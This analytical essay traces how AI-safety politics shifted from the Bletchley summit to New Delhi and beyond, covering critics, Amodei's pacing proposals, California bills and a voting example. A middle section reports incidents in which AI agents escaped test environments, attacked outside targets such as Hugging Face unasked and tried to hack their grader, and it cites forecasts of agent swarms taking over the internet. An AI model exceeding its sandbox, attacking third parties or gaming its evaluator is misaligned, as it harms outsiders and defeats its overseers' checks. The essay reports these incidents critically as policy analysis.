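Bletchley had about 150 participants. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) put attendance in New Delhi at 300,000 and called the event "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". Alanoca and Okolo's *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (2026) put attendance at 600,000.

Indian officials had called the summit's working area on safety "Safe and Trusted AI". The corresponding heading in the AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration is "Secure and Trusted AI", the same change from safety to security that Britain had made in the name of its institute.

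Under that heading, governments recognised the importance of security, of voluntary measures led by industry and of policies "that enable innovation". They also noted the creation of a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. They wrote nothing about biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or catastrophic harm. In Paris, governments had at least praised the earlier summits' work on safety.

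AI-ethics critics also lost ground. The New Delhi declaration drops the Paris statement's references to human rights, gender equality and market concentration, and it does not mention bias, discrimination or privacy. It does mention energy use and retraining for workers, but governments committed to very little on either, and the word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the short text.

The declaration was easy to sign because its text was so weak. The published list of signatories has 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund, and Brookings later gave a total of about 91. China signed, as did Britain and the United States, which had refused to sign in Paris. Brookings thought the American signature might show some openness to voluntary cooperation. The United States may equally have signed because the declaration required nothing of it.

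### The American position

Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, led the US delegation. In Kratsios (2026), *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, he told the other governments that "we totally reject global governance of AI". He welcomed the summits' shift from safety to action to impact but suspected that the new names were mostly "cosmetic", and he complained that bodies such as the UN's dialogue on AI still had an atmosphere of fear. He thought the summits still focused too much on safety, though frontier-safety advocates thought it had almost disappeared from them.

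Kratsios also attacked "ideological, risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity", which he said were excuses for central control. AI-ethics critics had spent three years contrasting these subjects with speculative talk of extinction. Kratsios dismissed both sets of concerns, much as Marc Andreessen had in his manifesto.

Kratsios then argued that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" entrenches incumbents and isolates developing countries. The first claim was the familiar charge of regulatory capture. The second suited both the New Delhi audience and a speech that also promoted a programme to export American chips, cloud services and models. But it fits badly with the rest of the speech, because when he listed the extra barriers that developing countries face, he named the cost of equipment and a shortage of technical skill and did not mention safety rules.

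### How rights groups judged the summit

In *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (2026), Apar Gupta, founder of India's Internet Freedom Foundation, reported that government bodies helped organise about 40 per cent of the summit's 793 public events, and multinational companies and industry associations another 35 per cent. Chief executives had their own round table, but trade unionists and human rights defenders had no equivalent forum. Words such as "surveillance", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly absent from the titles of the main sessions.

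Gupta called his keyword search rough, and he published it the day before the summit opened, so it covers the programme and not what speakers said. Mozilla's *Behind the Velvet Rope* gave a more favourable account from the event. It argued that safety had not disappeared, because people had discussed language, bias, online safety and jobs instead of "human annihilation".

Most other rights groups held views closer to Gupta's. Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices* (2026) called the whole summit series "largely irrelevant and ineffective" at advancing binding protections, and pointed to facial recognition and automated welfare decisions in India. Tech Policy Press published a similar complaint about the declaration's treatment of human rights. Organisers closed the venue to the public on the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke, which shut out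 people who had registered.

Amber Sinha, the head of European Digital Rights, argued in *India’s AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity* (2026) that India, like France in Paris, had treated its summit as a trade event meant mainly to attract investment. By that measure India did well, since it expected more than $200 billion over two years.

The New Delhi summit fits the distraction argument poorly. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate (2026) had recalled that argument shortly before the summit, but by then extinction was no longer taking up the agenda. Government departments and companies filled most of it, and discrimination still got little space. The same had happened in Washington in 2025 under very different politicians.

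An opinion piece in the Deccan Herald conceded that the 2023 Bletchley summit was exclusive, but judged it the closest the series had come to concrete commitments and to bringing AI's promoters face to face with their critics. It reached this verdict even though it also quotes the statement in which civil society participants had criticised Bletchley for favouring industry.

Severe risks were still discussed on the margins of the New Delhi summit. Yoshua Bengio presented the second International AI Safety Report there, although the United States had withheld its support. Brookings described several side events on testing, and one problem discussed at them was that new models were outgrowing the tests researchers had designed for them.

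### A summer of incidents and a resignation

In July 2026, staff at the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,386 of them eventually signed. They thought their employers might be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools that a slowdown would need, though they did not ask for a slowdown itself.

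OpenAI and Anthropic then disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). In the more serious case, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets, including Hugging Face, without being asked to. They also tried to hack the program grading their work. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small.

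Anthropic's own assessment of its incidents, published in September, shows that the cause could be mundane. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

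Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. In posts on X that reached more than 100 million people overnight, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He hoped American companies would agree to slow down, and thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models.

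Coxon was a junior employee, but senior people supported him. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned the day before Coxon resigned that the world was unprepared. Senator Bernie Sanders had recently proposed a law to ban superintelligent models.

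### The companies ask to slow down

On Saturday 12 September, the heads of four rival companies endorsed slower AI development within nine hours. Dario Amodei published an essay in the morning. Berkowitz (2026) recounted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", Sam Altman agreed, and Demis Hassabis called the direction correct. Berkowitz wrote that Musk had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, but Musk signed the pause letter in 2023.

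Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same continuous access as its employees, so that they can check its safety work and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
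3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, especially China.

Amodei still agreed with the pause letter's critics that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He thought studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He had changed his mind since then because AI was now speeding up the work of building better AI, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of badly aligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. That is a forecast, and the incident itself supports only the weaker claim that such agents will attack strangers in pursuit of a task.

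In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: risk assessments, testing and audits, the embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing across the industry.

### Two charges of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a former adviser to Trump, replied the night Amodei's first essay came out. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that failing to do so would prove the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or a trick to influence the election. He and others in Silicon Valley also warned that China would catch up. Amodei had partly conceded this, since he wanted American companies to slow down by no more than the length of their lead.

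Timnit Gebru had called the warnings a distraction in WIRED the day before. She went further in a broadcast on 1 October, soon after winning a Right Livelihood Award. According to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accused Musk, Altman and Amodei of "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing faulty and unreliable ones. She thought they were lobbying to regulate themselves so that nobody could hold them liable under existing law. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, the version published by Goodman (2026), quotes her calling this "a ploy for regulatory capture".

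Sacks and Gebru used the same term to accuse companies of opposite things. If a company slowed down voluntarily, as Sacks demanded, it would be practising the self-regulation that Gebru condemned. If it asked for a law, it would confirm Sacks's suspicion. Anthropic did some of both. Its November principles count against the claim that it wanted only to regulate itself, because they would become binding law. But the five principles do not include liability for harm, which matters most to Gebru.

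Dave Karpf, who has long dissected technology executives' manifestos, took a position between them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse and granted that the concern might be genuine. But he objected to letting the industry set the pace. Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

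Amodei's text partly supports Karpf. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do their safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and admitted that some forms of coordination were legally difficult, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. An agreement among the leading developers to slow down together could preserve their current ranking, so this part of the capture charge is stronger than it was in 2023, when they were only asking for licences.

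### Whether Coxon was marketing

Coxon had expected the accusation and denied that the fear was a "marketing stunt". His conduct is fairly good evidence for his denial. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still had a financial interest in the industry through his shares in OpenAI, but publicly accusing OpenAI of recklessness was unlikely to raise their value.

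None of this clears the executives, because a company can profit from a resignation even if it is honest. But Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work. If safety was the reason, OpenAI accepted a real financial cost, though a company may have other reasons to delay a sale.

The science writer Philip Ball objected to how the press had treated Coxon. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect on 7 October, he wrote that journalists had hardly asked where such claims came from and had assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance of human extinction within a decade was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only express shock. Ball argued that the industry had spent years teaching the public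 to respond this way, and that the right reply was to challenge the framing rather than the numbers.

Ball quoted Emily Bender, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Amba Kak had made nearly the same complaint about the letters of 2023. The complaint is fair about the numbers, since nobody can measure the probability of extinction and training models does not teach anyone how to. But Coxon and Hubinger were also describing what their companies could do and how well they had prepared, and an employee knows more about those subjects than an outside critic.

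Sceptics outside both camps also took part, including Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who debated the danger with the blogger Scott Alexander. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker had argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, so there is no reason to expect a clever machine to seek power. The summer's incidents do not refute that argument, but they make it less reassuring, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without needing any desire for power.

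### Trump, the Pentagon and the online backlash

On 14 September, President Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX". Around the same time, the White House reposted a Pentagon account's statement that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Accelerationists had been attacking effective altruism since 2022.

Both posts appear in Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, which asks whether the criticism of Coxon and his supporters was spontaneous. Tyler Johnston founded the Midas Project, a watchdog that presses AI companies to keep their safety promises, so he was a party to the argument. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and to identify dozens of accounts that were spreading the criticism. He then sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including these:

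- effective altruism is a "doomer cult"
- AI safety belongs to the "woke left"
- METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is not to be trusted
- existing liability law can take the place of new regulation.

Each line had circulated before but became much more common after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, the AI industry or its political groups, including Andreessen's investment firm and Leading the Future, the network the firm helps fund. But Johnston also found active accounts with no known link to the industry, and a few on the left that dismissed the fears as industry hype.

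Johnston shows that people with a financial interest were prominent in the backlash, but not that they directed it. All nine lines rose after the same two events, as they would if many people had reacted separately to the news. He also chose the accounts because they were spreading the criticism, so we cannot infer from his figures how many sceptics in general have ties to the industry. A fair test of unusual coordination would apply the same method to the accounts that supported Coxon. Johnston accepts that well-funded groups were promoting the other side.

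Gebru wanted courts to apply existing liability law to AI companies because she thought they were escaping it. In the fourth line of argument, the accounts in the study cited the same law as a reason not to pass new laws.

### What had changed since 2023

| Argument | In 2023 | In 2026 | Effect of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feared systems do not exist | LeCun: nobody had a design for a system as intelligent as a dog | Gebru: companies exaggerate faulty products | Much weaker, since agents have attacked real systems without instructions |
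| The warnings are marketing | Bender, Gebru and Whittaker | Gebru | Weaker for Coxon; unsettled for the executives |
| Rules would protect the leading companies | Andreessen, Ng and LeCun | Sacks; in another form, Karpf | Stronger where rivals want to agree on a common pace |
| Present harms matter more | AI-ethics critics and Nature's editors | Gebru, with new emphasis on autonomous weapons | Present harms persist, but the dividing line is less clear |
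| Effective altruists are behind it | Accelerationists and Gebru, for different reasons | Accelerationists and a Pentagon account | Weaker, since the heads of all four leading companies gave their support |

The first row changed most. Kapoor and Narayanan had contrasted loss of control with ordinary computer security, but by 2026 a model that acted against its operators' intentions had also breached another company's security. The incidents make it hard to maintain, as Anne Bouverot did before the Paris summit, that there is no evidence of AI escaping human control, though they do not show that AI will cause extinction.

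They also complicate Gebru's contrast between faulty systems and powerful ones. An agent that attacks the wrong target is faulty in her sense, but it is dangerous because it is capable enough to succeed. One of the computer scientists who commented on *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that leading agents could now find and exploit flaws in real software.

Her newer subjects are harder to classify as either present or future harms. Autonomous weapons can kill many people without superintelligence, and officials at Bletchley would have recognised them as a severe risk. In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, a November podcast with Duran (2026), she also condemned the environmental damage from data centres. The concern was not new, but by 2026 data centres had become locally unpopular across the United States.

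AI-ethics critics, one of the two camps in the press coverage of 2023, may have lost some visibility. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide to the debate written by the news agency AFP three days after Amodei's essay, sorts the participants into doomers, accelerationists and cautious large companies. It includes nobody who speaks for people harmed by AI today. One article is weak evidence, but discrimination also lost prominence at the last two summits.

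### Trump's next moves and the plans for Geneva

Trump later moved away from the word "hoax". On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told Reuters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". The alarm had therefore changed how he spoke and led to the new task force, but he still opposed strict rules.

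The next summit, in Geneva, will test other governments. Switzerland announced its theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", before Coxon resigned, so it cannot be a response to his resignation. "Trust" is as broad a heading as it was in Paris, and Swiss officials could use it to cover severe risks, human rights or neither.

Tech Policy Press has already published a call from rights groups for an open, inclusive and rights-focused summit in Geneva, with an agenda that starts with civil society. Alanoca and Okolo reported that advocates wanted a change of course after corporations dominated the New Delhi summit. Frontier-safety advocates also have reason to care about Geneva, because the last of Amodei's three steps requires an agreement with China. China and the United States both signed the New Delhi declaration, but only after its drafters had left out everything that such an agreement would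 need to cover.

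## Why opposed critics reinforced one another, and how much it mattered

In New Delhi, governments signed a declaration that mentioned neither catastrophic risk nor discrimination. That suited accelerationists, but not AI-ethics critics, who had spent three years asking for binding rules. The two groups had attacked the Bletchley agenda without coordinating, but their attacks could still have reinforced each other in at least five ways. The best evidence for several of these comes from California in 2024, where legislators considered one bill on catastrophic risk and another on discrimination.

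### Agreement on what to reject

People can agree that a proposal is bad without agreeing on what should replace it. Opponents of SB 1047, Scott Wiener's bill on the most expensive AI models, were in this position in August 2024. CalChamber (2024), the news service of the California Chamber of Commerce, collected their objections. The Chamber disliked the cost and legal risk to business. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, feared for open-source developers and university research. Researchers from nine universities thought forecasts of AI risk were unscientific. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from San Jose, thought the bill neglected present harms.

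Wiener had to defend one text against all the bill's critics, none of whom had to draft an alternative that the others would accept. A change that pleased one opponent could annoy another. The late amendments eased the Chamber's complaints but did not address Lofgren's. Adding rules on discrimination might have won Lofgren over, but the Chamber was already fighting a separate bill on that subject.

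The same mechanism can also protect regulation. The coalition that fought the ban on state AI laws in 2025 agreed on what it opposed but had no common bill either.

### Borrowed experts

In a letter to Wiener on 7 August, published by the House Science Committee (2024), Lofgren complained that his bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored discrimination, deepfakes and environmental damage. Two days later, the Chamber quoted that complaint in its own argument against the bill.

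Lofgren also relied on experts, citing Kapoor and colleagues' work on open models to support her statement that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced AI. Her statement is consistent with their findings, but a reader could easily mistake a lack of evidence of harm for evidence of safety.

Free-market groups did the same. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* listed the left-leaning Center for American Progress among the supporters of open-source AI. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) complained that existential risk gets most of the attention "while other risks are downplayed", and cited an essay by AI researchers on how such talk distorts research funding and regulation. They themselves worried that it would lead to strict rules and hold back useful innovation. A year earlier, Weiss-Blatt's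 Techdirt article *The AI Doomers' Playbook* had quoted Lee Vinsel, the historian who coined "criti-hype".

In each case, opponents of regulation gained from the reputation of people with no obvious commercial interest. Quoting a good argument from another camp is acceptable, but it becomes misleading when the person quoting it opposes the remedy the argument calls for.

Most of this material came from letters, essays and interviews, because researchers on the two sides seldom argued with each other in their papers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used an AI model to score 3,536 papers on safety and ethics for how far each engaged with the other field. The model classed 95.4 per cent as disengaged and only 32 papers as attempts to discredit the other side. The paper also warns of "superficial co-optation", in which people invoke another group's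 concerns as cover without changing their own priorities. That warning was about the two research fields, but the description fits the Chamber well.

### Enemies on left and right

Effective altruists had trouble finding defenders in either party, though a movement that one party dislikes can usually find them in the other. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* repeats a former Biden official's view that people in Silicon Valley see effective altruists as barely to the right of Elizabeth Warren, a senator known for wanting to regulate big business, while people on the left in Washington think they are "the devil". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, by the journalist Eva Roytburg (2025), reports that in November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, blamed public dislike of AI on a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

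Politicians of either party could therefore ignore frontier-safety advocates without offending many of their own allies. This probably made it easier for governments to drop the subject, but the effect was limited. California's Democratic legislature still passed SB 1047 at the height of the attacks on effective altruism, and voters were not turning towards accelerationism. In an NBC News poll cited by Transformer, AI had a worse net rating than ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Frontier-safety advocates seem to have lost the most legitimacy among people who follow AI policy closely, who are also the people most likely to plan a summit.

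### A crowded agenda

When a summit host adds more subjects, each gets less time. The Paris summit had five official themes and, by CSIS's count, around 100 side events over about ten days. Some side events dealt with loss of control, but the leaders hardly mentioned it. eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, also found that safety had been demoted in the wording of the Paris statement. Governments merely "noted" the companies' voluntary safety commitments, which in diplomatic language barely acknowledges them.

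Much of the space that frontier safety lost went to investment, energy, jobs and development. It did not go to discrimination, which governments also left out of the statement.

Campaigners have also argued about whether to build a broad coalition. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that a popular movement would become an "omnicause", and that legislators would then drop extinction risk in favour of more popular demands. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, replies that Congress will listen to whichever organised groups turn up, so a small movement on its own will lose anyway. Safety received less attention as the summ

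its' programme grew, which supports Leicht's view. But frontier-safety advocates could hardly have defeated the proposed ban on state AI laws without child-safety groups and Republican governors, which supports McCoy's.

Switzerland's plans for the Geneva summit so far suggest another broad agenda. In July 2026, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported that he wanted AI rooted in human rights and named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as the threats. These concerns are much closer to those of AI-ethics critics than to Bletchley's. But he was speaking for a coalition of about forty countries at a UN meeting, so his list may not become the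 summit's programme.

### When nothing passes

If legislators cannot agree on new rules, companies keep the freedom they already have. People who want no rules therefore need only prevent agreement.

The other Californian bill, AB 2930, was introduced by Democratic assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have made companies assess every year whether the software they used for decisions on jobs, housing or credit discriminated against anyone, tell people about the software and, where technically feasible, let them opt out. The Chamber and 20 other business groups opposed it in an April 2024 letter, published as CCIA's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Tools* (2024). The groups shared the aim of reducing bias but argued that existing civil rights law already covered it, that the bill's definitions were vague, and that fines of $25,000 per violation were too high.

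By the end of August, the bill covered only employment. Legislators shelved it about 15 minutes before their session ended, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 four weeks later. Legal Dive reported that Wiener said the veto meant companies building powerful AI "face no binding restrictions" from American policymakers.

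California did pass some new laws on present harms. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) said he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days. But the broad bill on discrimination failed, and so did its successor, which Bauer-Kahan held back in September 2025 after technology companies objected, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025). Later that month, Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's milder bill on frontier models. The frontier-safety camp eventually did better in California than the campaign against algorithmic discrimination.

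Inaction favours opponents of regulation only where there are no rules yet. When the Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws in July 2025, those laws stayed in force. International summits started with no binding limits on frontier models, so every failure to agree left the models without such limits, as accelerationists wanted.

### Baptists and bootleggers, the other way round

Marc Andreessen cast people who fear extinction as the Baptists, who want regulation for moral reasons, and large AI companies as the bootleggers, who profit from it. Events in California suggest that a similar pairing worked against regulation. AI-ethics critics gave moral reasons for rejecting a law on frontier models, and industry profited from having no law. In April the Chamber opposed an anti-discrimination bill, and in August it quoted a complaint that another bill ignored discrimination.

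In Bruce Yandle's original theory, the Baptists get the bar closures they wanted. Here the discrimination bill failed first, so the case is closer to Andreessen's version, in which the Baptists are dupes.

But the Chamber and the free-market coalition would almost certainly have opposed SB 1047 even without the argument about present harms. The Chamber's article quotes only one sentence about present harms and is otherwise mostly about liability, cost and open-source software. The coalition's letter lists four objections to the bill and doesn't mention present harms.

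The argument may have mattered more to Democrats, who could not easily reject a safety bill just because business disliked it. According to the San Francisco Chronicle (2024), members of Congress complained in their letter against the bill that it focused on the most extreme harms and paid too little attention to deepfakes and disinformation. Whether this influenced Newsom is unknown.

AI-ethics critics can reply that they asked for stricter laws all along. In *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*, Hanna and Bender wanted research-based "solid policy" that would stop people from using AI to hurt others. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* argues that the public cannot hold the industry accountable without confronting the power of its largest companies. The National Organization for Women and several unions supported SB 1047.

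This is a good answer to any charge that the critics worked for industry, but it does not show that industry gained nothing from their arguments. Still, it would be unreasonable to ask critics to keep quiet about a bill's faults because a lobbyist might quote them. It would have been more reasonable to ask them to say whether they preferred an imperfect law on frontier models to no law.

### A vote among 100 delegates

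To see why that preference matters, suppose 100 delegates must choose between rules on frontier AI, rules on present harms, and no rules.

| Delegates | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Frontier rules | Present-harm rules | None |
| 25 | Present-harm rules | None | Frontier rules |
| 35 | None | Present-harm rules | Frontier rules |

Present-harm rules have the fewest first choices, but they beat either other option in a head-to-head vote. They beat frontier rules 60 to 40, because the groups of 25 and 35 prefer them, and "none" 65 to 35, because the groups of 40 and 25 prefer them.

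If present-harm rules are not on offer, perhaps because the organisers have left that subject to other bodies, "None" beats frontier rules by 60 to 40, even though 65 of the 100 delegates rank some kind of rule first.

If the 25 instead put frontier rules second and "none" last, frontier rules win by 65 to 35, although nobody has changed their first choice. Frontier rules would still win, by 51 to 49, if only 11 of the 25 did this.

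The 40 could also put present-harm rules on the ballot and get their second choice instead of their last. A joint proposal would be possible too, since the two fields share some problems. Roytburg and Miller point out that ethics researchers who want transparency and safety researchers who try to interpret models both work with opaque systems.

Governments at summits negotiate until nobody refuses the text, rather than voting as in this example. The host also largely decides what they discuss. Under those conditions, the 35 delegates who want no rules could block any rules, whatever the 25 delegates' second choice was. The example shows why second choices matter, but it cannot explain what happened in Paris or New Delhi.

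### Other causes of the summits' change

The summits might have changed without the critics. Any cause of the change must have come before it and would probably have left some trace in the governments' wording. The table shows the results of both tests.

| Possible cause | Timing | Wording of the summit texts |
|---|---|---|
| Host interests | Fits; France had its themes by mid-2024 | Strong match in Paris (energy, open models, market concentration) and in New Delhi (innovation, voluntary measures) |
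| Industrial competition | Fits; France was already protecting Mistral in the EU talks of November 2023 | Some match, though competition is clearer in speeches and investment announcements |
| Changes of government | Donald Trump's election came too late for the French themes but before New Delhi | Weak match in Paris, stronger in New Delhi |
| DeepSeek | Too late for the French themes and name | Weak; France already favoured open models |
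| The safety movement's own strategy | Fits; it began long before Bletchley | Indirect; governments stretched the word "safety", then replaced it |
| The critics | Fits; they began in 2023 | Mixed; openness and concentration appear in Paris, but bias disappears |

Host countries' interests best explain the change in the summit agenda. eTrade for all sees "French handwriting" in the Paris statement's emphasis on energy-friendly AI, because France has a large nuclear industry. President Macron described a European model of AI that protects intellectual property, creativity and young people. CSIS noted that he chose these over fundamental rights, safety and trustworthiness, which had been the EU's main themes since 2020.

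It is hard to distinguish the critics' influence from the host's where both wanted the same thing. AI-ethics critics could have inspired the sentence against market concentration, but so could France's commercial interests. Bias is a better test because it mattered greatly to AI-ethics critics but had little commercial value for France. The topic dropped out of the text, which suggests that French officials took up only the criticism that suited them.

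Industrial competition is hard to distinguish from host interests because France and India both wanted investment. But it helps explain why such different governments moved in the same direction, which a single host's preferences cannot. In Paris, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said leadership in AI was still "up for grabs" and added €50 billion to a planned €150 billion of private investment. DeepSeek's success that January may have made her claim easier to believe, but governments were competing for AI companies well before then.

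A change of government explains American policy much better than it explains the Paris statement. American officials reportedly wanted three subjects left out of that statement, and two of them stayed in. Britain also changed government in July 2024, when Labour replaced Rishi Sunak's Conservatives, but the new ministers kept the AI Safety Institute he had set up.

The critics' clearest contribution was to supply arguments. Anne Bouverot and JD Vance could both draw on objections that critics had been making since 2023. France and the United States had their own reasons to change course, and the criticism made the change easier to defend.

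### The safety movement's own strategy

Ten days before the Paris summit, the magazine Palladium published *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025), which argued that people who fear extinction from AI had caused much of their own trouble because their warnings had sped up AI development. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, met its founder at an event held by Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute. Yudkowsky's arguments inspired OpenAI's founders, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

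Landau-Taylor expected the same mistake with governments. If campaigners convinced Washington that AI would decide humanity's future, he argued, officials would develop it for military purposes instead of stopping it. He also thought the movement had no agreed programme. Its members disagreed over whether to adopt safety benchmarks, which some thought created false confidence, and over whether to keep China behind or seek a treaty with it.

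He also reversed the distraction argument, complaining that people worried about bias and misinformation had taken over the name "AI safety" to borrow the scientific authority of those who feared extinction. The original group moved to "AI alignment", and outsiders took that name too.

The complaint about the name fits the summit texts fairly well. At Bletchley, governments had already stretched "safety" to cover almost every value, so later hosts could more easily keep the word while changing the subject. His account of how the companies began is less useful here, because those events came before Bletchley and cannot explain why the summits changed after it. His prediction about governments was partly right. Leaders in Paris accepted that AI was enormously powerful and mostly wanted more of it, and Britain's institute began working with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. But leaders could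 have recognised AI's importance from ChatGPT without campaigners, and private companies still build the leading models.

Landau-Taylor's case against delay is weaker. He argued that buying time is pointless because American institutions are getting worse, but many people who want a slowdown want the time for technical research, which can accumulate even while governments decline. He also saw no good reason to think superintelligence was coming soon. That view became harder to defend in 2026, when more than a thousand employees of the leading companies warned that they might be close to automating AI research.

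People inside the movement have made some of the same criticisms. In a survey described by Transformer, 17 prominent AI-safety experts named the movement's biggest mistakes, and their main complaints were overly theoretical arguments and insularity. For years the movement's leaders had preferred private meetings with officials and executives to public campaigns. That approach worked well with Sunak, who could put their concerns at the centre of a summit, but it left them with few organised supporters when other hosts took over the summits.

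### What survived outside the summits

Most of what began at Bletchley still exists. The British and American institutes survive under new names, and Yoshua Bengio's group has published two full reports. It is less clear whether the companies' testing arrangement has survived. CSIS reported that China had set up its own counterpart to the safety institutes.

The later summits set no limits on frontier AI, but the European Union and California have since placed binding duties on the developers of the most powerful models.

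In 2026, three US state legislators went further. Alex Bores of New York, Daniel Didech of Illinois and Senator Scott Wiener of California asked the leading AI companies to immediately negotiate a shared limit on their pace and let outsiders verify it. Wiener's office announced the proposal, which the three called a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework and did not intend as a substitute for law.

The Bletchley agenda lost most at the summits, where each new host could change the subject and dozens of governments had to accept the text. If the critics had discredited the agenda itself, it should have weakened everywhere, but Europe and California passed new laws despite the same criticism. Passing those laws required new majorities, so they are stronger evidence than the survival of the institutes, which could be due to inertia.
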